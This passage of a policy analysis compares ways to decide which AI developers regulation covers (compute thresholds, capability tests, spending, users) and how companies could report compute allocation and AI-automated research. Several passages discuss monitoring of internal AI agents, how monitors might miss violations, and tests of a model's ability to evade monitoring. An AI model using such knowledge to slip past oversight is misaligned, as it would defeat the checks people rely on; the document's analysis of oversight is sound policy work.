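| Fixed, with no revision | 10²⁶ | A, B, C |
| Fixed, but an agency halves it | 5 × 10²⁵ | A, B, C, D |
| Falls threefold every year | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | A, B, C, D |
| Rises fivefold every year | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | A |
| One-tenth of the largest known run | 5 × 10²⁶ | A, B |

Only a lower threshold catches Model D. The falling schedule catches it automatically, while the agency has to learn about the model first. But the scheduled threshold keeps falling whether or not smaller models have become more dangerous, and in 2029 it reaches 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and covers models like E. The threshold can also fall too slowly. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a developer in 2028 could match a 2026 model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP using only 2.8 × 10²⁴. Model E might then be as capable as the models the law originally covered, yet remain below the threshold until 2029.

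The relative threshold works worst for efficient developers. It rises whenever another company trains a larger model, so Model D can stop being covered by the law without changing. The threshold also depends on information that companies keep secret. If only Model A's developer knew how much compute it had used, the largest known run would be Model B's, and the threshold would be 8 × 10²⁵ instead of 5 × 10²⁶, so Model C would be covered.

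The same problem would arise if a legislature adopted this rule now. A tenth of Grok 4's compute is 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, half the state threshold. A tenth of the 10²⁷ FLOP that Sacks attributes to leading models is 10²⁶, which equals the state threshold and would still miss most of Anthropic's 2026 models. A threshold at about a thirtieth of the largest run would be 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP using Grok 4's compute or 3.2 × 10²⁵ using Sacks's figure, both fairly close to Anthropic's proposal.

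Giving an agency the power to revise the threshold seems the best of these options, because the agency can lower it when a model like D appears without committing to keep lowering it. In its comments on the draft of Bommasani and colleagues' report, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) recommended periodic reviews by a capable body. It also advised lawmakers to state the threshold's purpose in the law and give the body the information and expertise it needs. California's law had been in effect for 11 months when Anthropic revealed that most of its new models were below the threshold, so an agency that relied on public compute figures would have had little reason to revise the threshold sooner.

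## What could replace or accompany a compute threshold?

Lawmakers who doubt that training compute is a good enough guide to what to regulate could use capability tests, the developer's spending or revenue, the number of users, or some combination of these. Of these, spending comes closest to compute in how early a developer can estimate it and how easily an outsider can check it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the think tank CSIS, finds that the rules agree on how to govern frontier AI but differ on what to govern.

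### Capability tests

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue for outside audits of leading AI companies. They define frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems that are at most a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. Suppose the best score was 140 in December 2025 and 150 a year later. In December 2026, the definition would cover every model that scores at least 140.

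This threshold rises without anyone revising it, and developers can know it a year in advance because today's best score becomes the threshold in a year's time. But they learn their own models' scores only after training. The threshold also stops covering older models as it rises, although they are no less dangerous than before.

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that if progress slowed, very few systems would be covered. If the best score had risen only from 140 to 142, a model would have to be within two points of the best to count, at least until other developers caught up. A general score can also miss a specialised model, such as one that is trained on unusual data and is dangerous in a single field. They suggest a law could set several thresholds, one for general capability and others for particular risks, and cover any model that crosses at least one.

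OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a simpler measure: companies would agree on a limit on pre-training loss to guard against AI systems improving themselves without supervision. Anthropic's Kaplan replied that the limit would restrict the wrong models, according to IT之家. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the capability index. GPT-4.5 would reach a limit on loss before the more capable o3. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, but these figures support Kaplan's objection. He prefers a combination of measures that includes tests of the finished model and of its ability to evade monitoring.

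Even a test of the finished model depends on how the tester runs it. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of completing a hacking task in one attempt, and the law covers models with at least a 50% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − 0.8ⁿ

That is 49% for three attempts and 59% for four, so one extra attempt moves the same model from below the bar to above it. A legal test would have to specify the number of attempts, the tools and the inference compute. It would also need regular updates, because users find ways to get better results from a model after its release.

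Developers might also avoid looking for dangerous abilities if finding one brought new duties. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025) describes this as especially harmful because the public relies on the companies for much of what it knows about these risks. It adds that dangerous properties are likely to emerge during training, when their presence is hardest to establish. A law could reduce the problem by requiring the tests regardless of what the developer expects to find, but it would then need another way to decide which developers must run them.

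### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed an order on 2 June 2026 that bases a federal review of AI models on a capability test. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities. The agencies also had to determine the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that decision after consulting other officials. The order mentions no amount of compute, revenue or users.

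A developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. Every step is voluntary, and the executive order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. An early draft would have made the review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

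The order came after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers. A test of hacking ability addresses that danger directly. Hacking ability would determine whether a model qualifies, regardless of whether it was trained with 10²⁴ or 10²⁷ FLOP. But the test has little bearing on other dangers. A model that is mediocre at hacking but gives expert help with a pathogen could fall outside the review.

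The White House said in early August that the framework for the reviews was ready, but would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). It had still not published the framework by 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

The agencies have good reasons to keep the test questions secret. Companies can't train a model on questions they haven't seen, and realistic hacking tasks might help criminals. But the agencies could still publish which skills they test and what score counts. Without that information, a developer can't plan for the review, and outsiders can't tell whether officials treat competitors alike.

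Recent events give the worry about unequal treatment some basis. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that such government involvement could be used against companies in conflict with the administration, Tom's Hardware reports. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic had sued.

It is also unclear how voluntary the system is in practice. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, wrote in August that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Conner calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. One case doesn't establish that the administration intervenes regularly,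 but it suggests that developers can't assume they are free to decline.

**Timing.** The review can begin only once there is a model to test, and by then a developer may have used the model internally for months. The original plan was a 90-day review. Sacks welcomed the cut to 30 days because companies could comply without delaying releases, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). The Congressional Research Service warns that the review may be too short to identify risks.

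Sacks also said the framework was meant only for a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", not for incremental versions of existing models. The order contains no such exemption, and adding one could let small gains add up without review. If each new version scored 3 points higher than the last and only a jump of 10 points triggered a review, a model could gain 15 points over five versions without being reviewed. The agencies could prevent this by comparing each version with the last version they reviewed.

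**Test quality.** The NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves no outside experts able to catch errors. It proposes independent assessments by federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, with the government still making the final decision. These centres depend on the federal government for money rather than on AI companies, and several already work with the agencies responsible for the test, so they would be better at catching technical mistakes than at resisting political pressure.

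A voluntary test also reveals little about models that developers never submit. The NSA's deputy director would not name the participating companies, as DiMolfetta reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). If Congress made the test mandatory, it would have to specify who must take it, and would probably go back to compute or company size to do so.

### Spending and revenue

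Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to cover large AI developers rather than particular models or uses. Their sample text applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration and say lawmakers could choose another amount or count only spending on compute. Ball co-wrote the paper before joining the White House science office, and the paper does not represent government policy.

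A company knows its research budget before it begins a training run, and auditors can check its past spending. Revenue is also easy to check, but a rule based on the previous year's revenue takes effect late. If a company made its first $700 million in 2027, a rule with a $500 million cutoff would not cover it until January 2028, however capable its models had become.

A company-based rule can also cover work that a threshold for individual models would miss. Suppose a company trains 40 models with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP each. None crosses the EU's threshold, but together they take 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about $400 million of compute at $126 million per 10²⁶ FLOP. Including staff and experiments, the company could easily spend more than $1 billion in a year. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that a system of dozens or hundreds of small models working together is safer than one large model just because each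 small model took less compute.

A developer might use a model it never releases to trade on financial markets or to help design the model's successor. Some dangers don't come from a particular model, for example if a foreign government steals a valuable training method or an employee sabotages safety systems. A company above the spending cutoff would be subject to the law in all these cases, but lawmakers would still have to write duties that address them. A rule that applied to large companies but required reports only on released models would miss these cases.

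Placing duties on a whole company also avoids disputes over what counts as a new model. Developers constantly fine-tune models, combine them and connect them to other software. A law could require a report at regular intervals, rather than for each new model, on any major new capabilities or dangerous behaviour in whatever the company is training, storing or running. The company would also report major decisions between those dates.

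Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of frontier developers in the United States at five to ten. They expect a spending threshold to need fewer revisions than a compute threshold because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. That is plausible over a few years, but the group of leading companies can change, as it did with the rapid rise of OpenAI and Anthropic.

The clearest problem for a revenue rule is a well-funded start-up, which can pay for training with investors' money before it has any customers. A start-up that raised $600 million could buy 10²⁶ FLOP of training for $126 million and have $474 million left for staff and experiments. Neither a revenue rule nor a $1 billion spending rule would cover it. Lowering the spending cutoff to $500 million would cover the start-up if it spent the money within a year, but would also cover more companies that are far from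 the frontier.

Companies could also try to stay below a cutoff by dividing their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related businesses as one, and that with so few companies involved, such attempts would be obvious. Disputes over what counts as research may be harder to settle. For example, engineers who run a product often also collect data for training the next model. Casper and colleagues propose accounting principles that cover costs as well as compute.

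The more fundamental objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to developers that spend little. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this and say they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. They suggest separate rules if only a manageable number of companies can build such models, and investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure if many can. They still think the biggest developers would need special oversight, because new kinds of risk are likely to appear there first.

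The simplest company-based rule is a list of names, which requires no measurement. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have signed a voluntary accord with the White House. They agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A newcomer has no commitments under the accord unless it signs, however capable its models are.

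### Number of users

Bommasani and colleagues include the number of users among possible thresholds, as a measure of a model's effect on society. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't propose a user threshold, but one of their arguments supports it. They argue that if hundreds of millions of people and businesses rely on one system, an attack on it could disrupt services across the economy, even if the model has no unusually dangerous abilities. Two models with the same test scores can therefore pose very different risks if far more people rely on one of them.

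User numbers are a much weaker guide to deliberate misuse. One person with a dangerous model could cause a disaster, and a model that a company uses only internally has no outside users. A regulator also learns the number only after release.

Users can also be hard to count. A developer may sell access to 100 businesses that each serve a million people, which could count as 100 users or 100 million. A developer that lets anyone download its model may never learn how many people use it. A user threshold would therefore work best for duties that matter after release, such as reporting outages and attacks, and for services whose operators already track their users.

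### Combined triggers

Lawmakers can combine these measures in a rule that covers companies meeting every condition or companies meeting at least one. Requiring every condition excludes more harmless cases than requiring only one, but it also misses more dangerous cases.

Suppose 10 of 100 models are dangerous. A compute threshold covers 70% of the dangerous models and 20% of the harmless ones, while a capability test covers 80% and 10%. If the two make mistakes independently, these are the results:

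| Rule | Dangerous models covered, out of 10 | Harmless models covered, out of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold only | 7 | 18 |
| Capability test only | 8 | 9 |
| Both conditions | 5.6 | 1.8 |
| Either condition | 9.4 | 25.2 |

These rates are invented, and in practice the two measures would make some of the same mistakes. For example, both might miss a small biological model. The choice depends on whether covering harmless models does more harm than missing dangerous ones. If coverage means only a short examination, covering the 25 harmless models is tolerable. If it means expensive safeguards, a legislator might prefer to require both conditions and accept missing almost half of the dangerous models.

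Brundage and colleagues suggest that regulators with technical expertise could quickly exempt models that a broad rule covers unnecessarily. This would help only if the regulator could hire enough experts to decide quickly. Brundage and colleagues also warn that requiring audits from too many companies could encourage auditors to produce cheap, superficial ones.

Lawmakers can also use a compute threshold to choose which companies to regulate, rather than which models. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a law that would cover any developer with at least one model above 10²⁶ FLOP and regulate all of that company's risky activities. California's law already does some of this for large developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider the approach a sensible intermediate step, although a company with very efficient training methods might never cross the threshold.

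### Four invented firms

The four invented firms below show how these rules differ. The cyber test's threshold is also invented because the real one is classified.

| Firm | Largest training run (FLOP) | Yearly revenue | Yearly AI research spending | Monthly users | Cyber test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large company | 6 × 10²⁵ | $20 billion | $8 billion | 300 million | Above the bar |
| Start-up | 2 × 10²⁵ | None | $600 million | 50 million, on a free app | Above the bar |
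| Mid-sized firm | 3 × 10²⁶ | $300 million | $1.5 billion | 2 million | Below the bar |
| Security firm | 10²⁴, added to an open model that took 4 × 10²⁵ | $30 million | $10 million | 5,000 | Above the bar |

We assume that all revenue comes from AI, that every firm offers its model in the EU and California, and that none successfully contests the EU's presumption of systemic risk. The user rule uses the EU's cutoff of 45 million users for online platforms.

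| Rule | Large company | Start-up | Mid-sized firm | Security firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, basic duties: 10²⁶ FLOP | No | No | Yes | No |
| California, full duties: 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million in revenue | No | No | No | No |
| EU systemic-risk duties: 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anthropic's proposal: 10²⁵ FLOP and a large company | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Revenue above $500 million | Yes | No | No | No |
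| Research spending above $1 billion | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| At least 45 million users | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Cyber test | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 10²⁶ FLOP and $1 billion in research spending | No | No | Yes | No |
| $1 billion in research spending or the cyber test | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

California's full duties apply to none of the four companies. The large company has 40 times the required revenue but no model above 10²⁶ FLOP. The mid-sized firm has enough compute but too little revenue, so it has only basic duties. It is the only one of the four with any duties, and its model did worst on the cyber test. A legislator worried about hacking would want to avoid that result, but one worried about biological weapons might be glad that the law covers the mid-sized firm, because its model could be dangerous in ways that a cyber test doesn't measure.

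The start-up has a capable model, but the revenue rule, the spending rule and Anthropic's proposal don't cover it. The user rule does, but only once the app is popular. If that took six months, the start-up would have no duties under the rule while it trained the model or during those six months. The EU's threshold would apply before training, but it would put heavier duties on a firm with no revenue.

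The security firm is the hardest to cover. Its additional training cost only about $1.3 million and used 2.5% as much compute as the original model, far below the third that would normally make the firm a provider under the EU's guidelines. Only the cyber test identifies its model as dangerous, and if that test were voluntary, as it is under Trump's order, the firm could choose not to submit the model. A legislator could instead require the original developer to check, before releasing an open model, how easily others could fine-tune it for hacking.

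The rule that applies to any firm with $1 billion in research spending or a model above the cyber bar covers all four firms, but identical duties would affect them very differently. If compliance cost $5 million a year, that would be a sixth of the security firm's revenue and 0.025% of the large company's. A better rule would give the two big spenders company-wide duties, including a duty to test their models for other dangers, and limit the smaller firms' duties to the model that crossed the bar. The regulator would still need a way to find the security firm's model, since neither its compute nor its developer's budget would attract attention.

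## What should companies report about their compute and automated research, and who can check it?

A training total describes one finished model, and training that model may have used only a small part of its developer's computing power that year. Suppose a company's chips can perform 10²⁷ operations in a year, and it trains one model with 10²⁶. It would report the same total whether it used the rest to serve customers, do safety research or run experiments for a more capable successor. These choices affect how soon stronger models arrive and how well anyone understands them. Several proposals from 2026 would therefore have companies report their compute allocation, meaning how they divide computing power among such uses.

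A training total also doesn't show whether people or AI systems did the research. AI systems now write code and help run experiments at the companies that build them. AI R&D automation is the share of research and engineering that AI systems do themselves. Taken far enough, it would lead to recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic describes in *When AI builds itself* as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human help. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened and was not inevitable.

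Automation may already have sped up AI progress in a way that regulators would be unlikely to notice from training compute totals alone. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research at the company's invitation. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's version of Epoch AI's capability index. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

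### A ledger of chip-hours

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company could account for all of its computing power, so that outsiders could check whether it has moved compute away from making its models more capable.

The company would first log everything its chips do. Each entry would give the number of chip-hours, the type of chip, the time, and the person or account behind the job. For research jobs, the company would also record the code and datasets. When a model answers queries, the company would record the model and how many tokens it processed. The log would link related entries, such as a training experiment and the AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) that started it.

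The company then converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an H100, and has AI and human reviewers sort the jobs. Dean and Larsen count a job as capability work if it makes models more capable at all, even if it also makes them safer. This includes experimenting with training methods, preparing data, training stronger models, and using AI internally in any way that helps with these. The company also estimates how much of its hardware was idle, for example because it was new or out of service.

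The company would publish the share of compute that went to each use, perhaps every two weeks. It would also publish its conversion ratios, its method, an estimated error rate and short descriptions of about 30 projects that it had not counted as capability work. It would choose these projects at random, with those that used more compute more likely to be chosen. An outside auditor would then verify the report.

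In Dean and Larsen's example of such a report, 64% of compute goes to capability research, 19% to serving customers, 4% to other research, and 4% to systems that monitor for misuse, while 7% is idle. The last 2% serves customers whose exchanges with the model later become training data, so it also contributes to capability.

For example, in two weeks a company might use 400,000 hours on H100 chips and 240,000 hours on a newer chip that does 2.5 times as much work per hour. The newer chips' time is equivalent to 600,000 H100-hours, so the company's total is 1 million H100-equivalent hours.

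| Use | H100 hours | Newer chip hours | H100-equivalent hours | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 200,000 | 20,000 | 250,000 | 25% |
| Watching for misuse | 40,000 | 0 | 40,000 | 4% |
| Capability research | 50,000 | 180,000 | 500,000 | 50% |
| Safety research | 30,000 | 4,000 | 40,000 | 4% |
| Teaching a model to notice its own mistakes | 10,000 | 36,000 | 100,000 | 10% |
| Idle | 70,000 | 0 | 70,000 | 7% |

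The company does most of its capability research on the newer chips, so without weighting, that research's share of chip-hours would be 36% instead of 50%. The exact weight matters less: if the newer chip counted as two H100s instead of 2.5, the share would be 47%. Any single ratio is a simplification, though, because a chip can be much faster at training but only slightly faster at answering queries.

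The project that teaches a model to notice its own mistakes could make the model safer and more useful. If the company calls it safety research, safety gets 14% of all compute and capability research gets 50%. Under Dean and Larsen's rule, it counts as capability research, and the shares become 4% and 60%. Safety's share of research compute alone falls from 22% to 6%, even though the work is the same.

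Dean and Larsen concede that they have no crisp definition of capability work and that many cases are borderline. Casper and colleagues warn that unclear rules for counting training compute leave room for loopholes, and the same applies to unclear rules about capability work.

The random sample of projects would catch large errors much more reliably than small ones. If projects that the company has put in the wrong category use a share m of its supposed non-capability compute, the chance that at least one appears among 30 independent draws is:

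1 − (1 − m)³⁰

That is about 96% if m is 10%, but only 45% if m is 2%. A reader would also have to recognise the mistake from a short description. Dean and Larsen think a determined company could evade the basic system, but they estimate that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6% even then.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, including Dean and Larsen, 2026) tentatively suggests that a government could require companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research. Companies would have to publish all the code and results from the safety share, with limited exceptions. An auditor would mainly check that they had published this material, and would not have to decide whether each project was really about safety. Companies would have little reason to label valuable capability research as safety research, because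 competitors could read it.

These minimums would leave only 5% for everything else, so they go well beyond reporting and are a way to slow companies down. The requirement to publish could work with much lower minimums, or with none. But some safety research is dangerous to publish, such as a working method for getting around a model's safeguards, so a company could need more than a few exceptions.

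### Anthropic's measures

In September 2026, Anthropic published three measures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. They cover the share of the company's AI research that AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute.

For the first, Anthropic built a prototype index using a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* defines the two levels that matter most for the results. At AL3, AI collaborates, doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises.

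Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. The 90% includes the work Claude led, so people and Claude collaborated on roughly two-thirds of the total.

Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal documents, and used Claude to rate how much of the work Claude had done. If Claude consistently overrated AI's part, the results would be too high in both February and August, so the increase between them is probably more reliable than the 26% figure. But even the increase could be misleading if Anthropic's staff documented their use of AI more thoroughly in August, or if a newer model rated the same work differently.

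The share of work credited to AI also depends on the unit. Suppose a team completes 100 tasks. Claude leads 26 that would each take a person half a day, and people lead 74 that each take five days. Claude leads 26% of the tasks but only about 3% of the work measured in human time. A regulator who wanted to compare companies would have to specify the unit, the evidence and who does the rating. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that having AI rate AI's work is risky.

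For the second measure, Anthropic reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checks each action before it happens, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 decisions, or more than 20,000 in total. Another system reviews the agents' actions afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and staff see about 50 of the most serious cases. These figures show how little of the work people check directly. They are much weaker evidence that the agents behave well, because a low rate of blocked actions could also mean that the monitor misses many bad ones. An outsider could test this by planting known violations and counting how many the monitor catches.

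Anthropic's figures on compute cover one week in July. Safety work that week took about 6% of the compute used for AI R&D and about 12% of the compute used for AI-driven research. Anthropic calls these estimates conservative. It also notes that compute is an imperfect measure of safety effort, because some safety research needs a lot of human expertise but little computing.

Readers can easily mistake a share of research compute for a share of all compute. *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary's report for Bloomberg, describes the same figures as 6 to 12% of the company's computing resources going to safety monitoring. If research took half of Anthropic's compute, 6% of research compute would be 3% of the total. In Dean and Larsen's example report, safety and other non-capability research takes 4% of all compute, or about 6% of research compute.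 A law should therefore require companies to report both percentages, or the hours used to calculate them.

### Faster research and faster progress

A company can automate a lot of research without improving its models much faster. The employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, but Anthropic's models improved only 1.9 times as fast as before.

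Both figures could be roughly right. Suppose a year-long project needs six months of staff work and six months of waiting for experiments. If AI makes the staff 12 times as productive, their part takes two weeks and the whole project takes six and a half months, so it is finished only 1.8 times as fast. Staff may also use AI for extra work that adds little to the final model.

The employees' estimates are the weaker evidence because they come from interviews and informal Slack polls. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and lack of detail in the questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

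Other evidence suggests a smaller acceleration, or none. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, reports that Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up in capability growth as of August 2026. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Anthropic's own September estimate, in the technical document for Claude Opus 5.5, was an acceleration of at least 1.5-fold. That minimum is less than a doubling, but the estimate doesn't rule one out.

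Part of the disagreement probably comes from which models each estimate includes. Mowshowitz writes that with public models alone, someone could argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos models, and otherwise continued at its old rate. He finds that implausible when METR's data on unreleased models are included. If he is right, outsiders who test only released models may notice an acceleration months late. But a few recent models from one company are a small sample, and METR's estimate has a correspondingly wide range.

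The cause is also uncertain. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* shows a steep improvement in the company's pre-training results in 2026. OpenAI attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only a smaller part to automation, although it says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its newest models. OpenAI also aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028, but a regulator can't infer from that target how much research AI does today. OpenAI's account also can't be compared directly with Anthropic's index, because the account explains faster progress while the index measures a share of work.

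The dispute matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy includes an early warning threshold for automated research. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but they considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. If a company's threshold depends on how fast its research is going, someone outside the company needs to be able to measure that speed.

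*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures that would help separate automation from its effects. Some would track whether automation speeds up capability research more than safety research, and whether human oversight keeps pace. Another is capital's share of research spending, the fraction that goes on things like computing rather than on people. If a company spent $3 billion on research compute and $1 billion on researchers, the share would be 75%. A rise could mean that AI was replacing researchers, but also that chips had become more expensive or experiments had grown. The share would be more informative alongside staff numbers and an index like Anthropic's.

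### What governments could require

Companies now choose whether to publish any of this. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes the evidence on automated research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". A company can also stop disclosing information it used to provide, as AI21 Labs did with its training compute.

California may make some of this reporting compulsory. The recommendations that Governor Newsom released in November 2026 would require developers to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters. The state could also limit the use of AI to design AI. The state would need the disclosures to know when such a limit made sense and whether companies obeyed it.

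Legislators would have to define "automate" carefully. Suppose an agent uses 50 chip-hours to plan an experiment and write the code, then starts a training run that takes 5,000. The company could report the 50 chip-hours the agent used, or 5,050, because the agent also decided how to use the other 5,000. The higher figure better reflects how much of the company's research AI controls, and the lower one how much AI labour the company uses. A company could report both by using the links in Dean and Larsen's log.

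The Institute for Progress asks for much more information but wants less of it to be compulsory. It wrote its 2026 report after more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had called on the US government to prepare to "pace" automated AI development. It recommends that companies share five kinds of information:

- general AI capabilities and what drives them, such as the contributions of data and reinforcement learning
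- how well AI performs research tasks, from writing code to choosing which experiments to run
- each company's use of AI in research, including staffing, how often people review the work, and how it divides compute among pre-training, reinforcement learning, experiments and customers
- each company's risk management and any incidents
- the documents that describe how a company intends its models to behave

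It recommends protecting whistleblowers, but would legally require companies to report only on risk management, incidents and intended behaviour. Industry bodies and employees would have to persuade companies to share the rest. This avoids writing measures into law before they are mature. But the institute calls information about companies' automated research a matter of "extraordinary public interest", which is hard to reconcile with leaving disclosure to the companies. A company that has just automated much of its research would have strong commercial reasons to keep that secret.

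A compromise would be to require a few broad figures now, such as the shares of compute used for customers, research and safety. Reporting experimental measures like the automation index could stay voluntary until researchers agree on a method. Companies already record computing use for their own budgets, so the broad figures would probably cost little to produce.

Several bills in Congress would also cover AI that companies use internally. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require regular confidential reports to the Department of Commerce on catastrophic risks from internal use. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would require reports on internal models that have shown, without prompting, that they can materially accelerate or automate AI research. According to the Institute for Progress, US federal and state law requires very little public disclosure of the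 first three kinds of information on its list.

### What each kind of check can confirm

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 technical ways to monitor or control computing. It finds that the EU, the UK and the revoked US order all relied on companies' own compute figures, and none had established an independent technical way to verify them. Regulators would therefore have to combine several kinds of evidence.

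| Evidence | What it can confirm | What remains unverified |
|---|---|---|
| Company logs | Which job, model and user each chip-hour went to | Whether the log is complete and the labels are right |
| Cloud providers' records | How many hours a customer bought, and on which chips | What the work was for, and any computing done elsewhere |
| Outside auditors | Whether the logs agree with code, documents and staff accounts | Anything the company does not show them |
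| Power and data-centre data | Roughly how much hardware is running | Whether it is training models, serving customers or doing other work |
| Counters on chips | How many operations each chip performs | The purpose of the operations |

Cloud providers' billing records can reveal gaps in a company's log. Suppose the company in the earlier example rents all its chips, and its providers billed it for 640,000 chip-hours but its log contains only 600,000. An auditor would know that 40,000 hours, about 6%, were missing. If the figures matched, the auditor could confirm the total but not whether the company had labelled the work correctly. The auditor would need records from every provider the company used.

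Software can sometimes infer what a customer is doing from power use, network traffic and how heavily the chips are used. Ansari cites classifiers that were 95% accurate at telling AI training from other computing, across ten types of model. At that rate, they would still mislabel about 500 of every 10,000 jobs. Identifying a job as training also doesn't establish its purpose, which a compute account would need to report, because a training run for safety research can look the same as one that makes a model more capable.

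Power data are even cruder. Ansari reports that training BLOOM, an open language model, took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. The Amazon site in New Carlisle has about 1.1 gigawatts, so a 1% change in its power use would be 11 megawatts, more than 70 times what BLOOM used. Power data could expose a large data centre that a company had left out of its accounts, but not a modest change in how the company used one. Ansari found no published study of how often such methods mistake other computing for AI training.

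Chips could eventually have built-in meters that record the computing work they do. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and power, but its makers designed them for debugging, and anyone with access to the chip's control software can access them. One proposal would add thousands of small security circuits to each chip. Each circuit would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up less than 1% of an H100. Nobody has built a working prototype of any such meter. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop one and another 4 years to deploy it widely. By that estimate, regulators could not have relied on these meters before late 2031, even if work had begun when his paper appeared in April 2026.

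The Institute for Progress wants the government and industry to test verification methods together sooner, and to build a data centre where outsiders can verify all the computing. That would improve checks on the amount of computing, but people would still have to judge what a research project was for, so any report on safety's share of compute needs auditors.

Auditors have already obtained unusual access. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes its study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies also gave METR some non-public information about how they used the models. In its later study of Anthropic, METR interviewed researchers and saw test scores for unreleased models. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several organisations ongoing access comparable to that of its own risk assessment staff.

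All these arrangements depend on the company's consent. METR's Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so the companies will keep working with them. To address this, California's recommendations would have the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies. The state could revoke the licence of an auditor that lost its independence or lacked the necessary expertise.

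California's *Executive Order N-9-26* gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027 to publish its criteria for independent verification organisations. The order also raised the question of whether the state should require large developers to host these organisations on site. An auditor working on site all year could watch how staff classify projects as they begin, which is likely to be more reliable than working out a project's purpose from a log months later.

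### Trade secrets and public evidence

An auditor can see confidential evidence, but the public then has to trust the auditor's judgement. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative in its study of automated research. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, describe most of the redacted material, and say when a finding depended on it.

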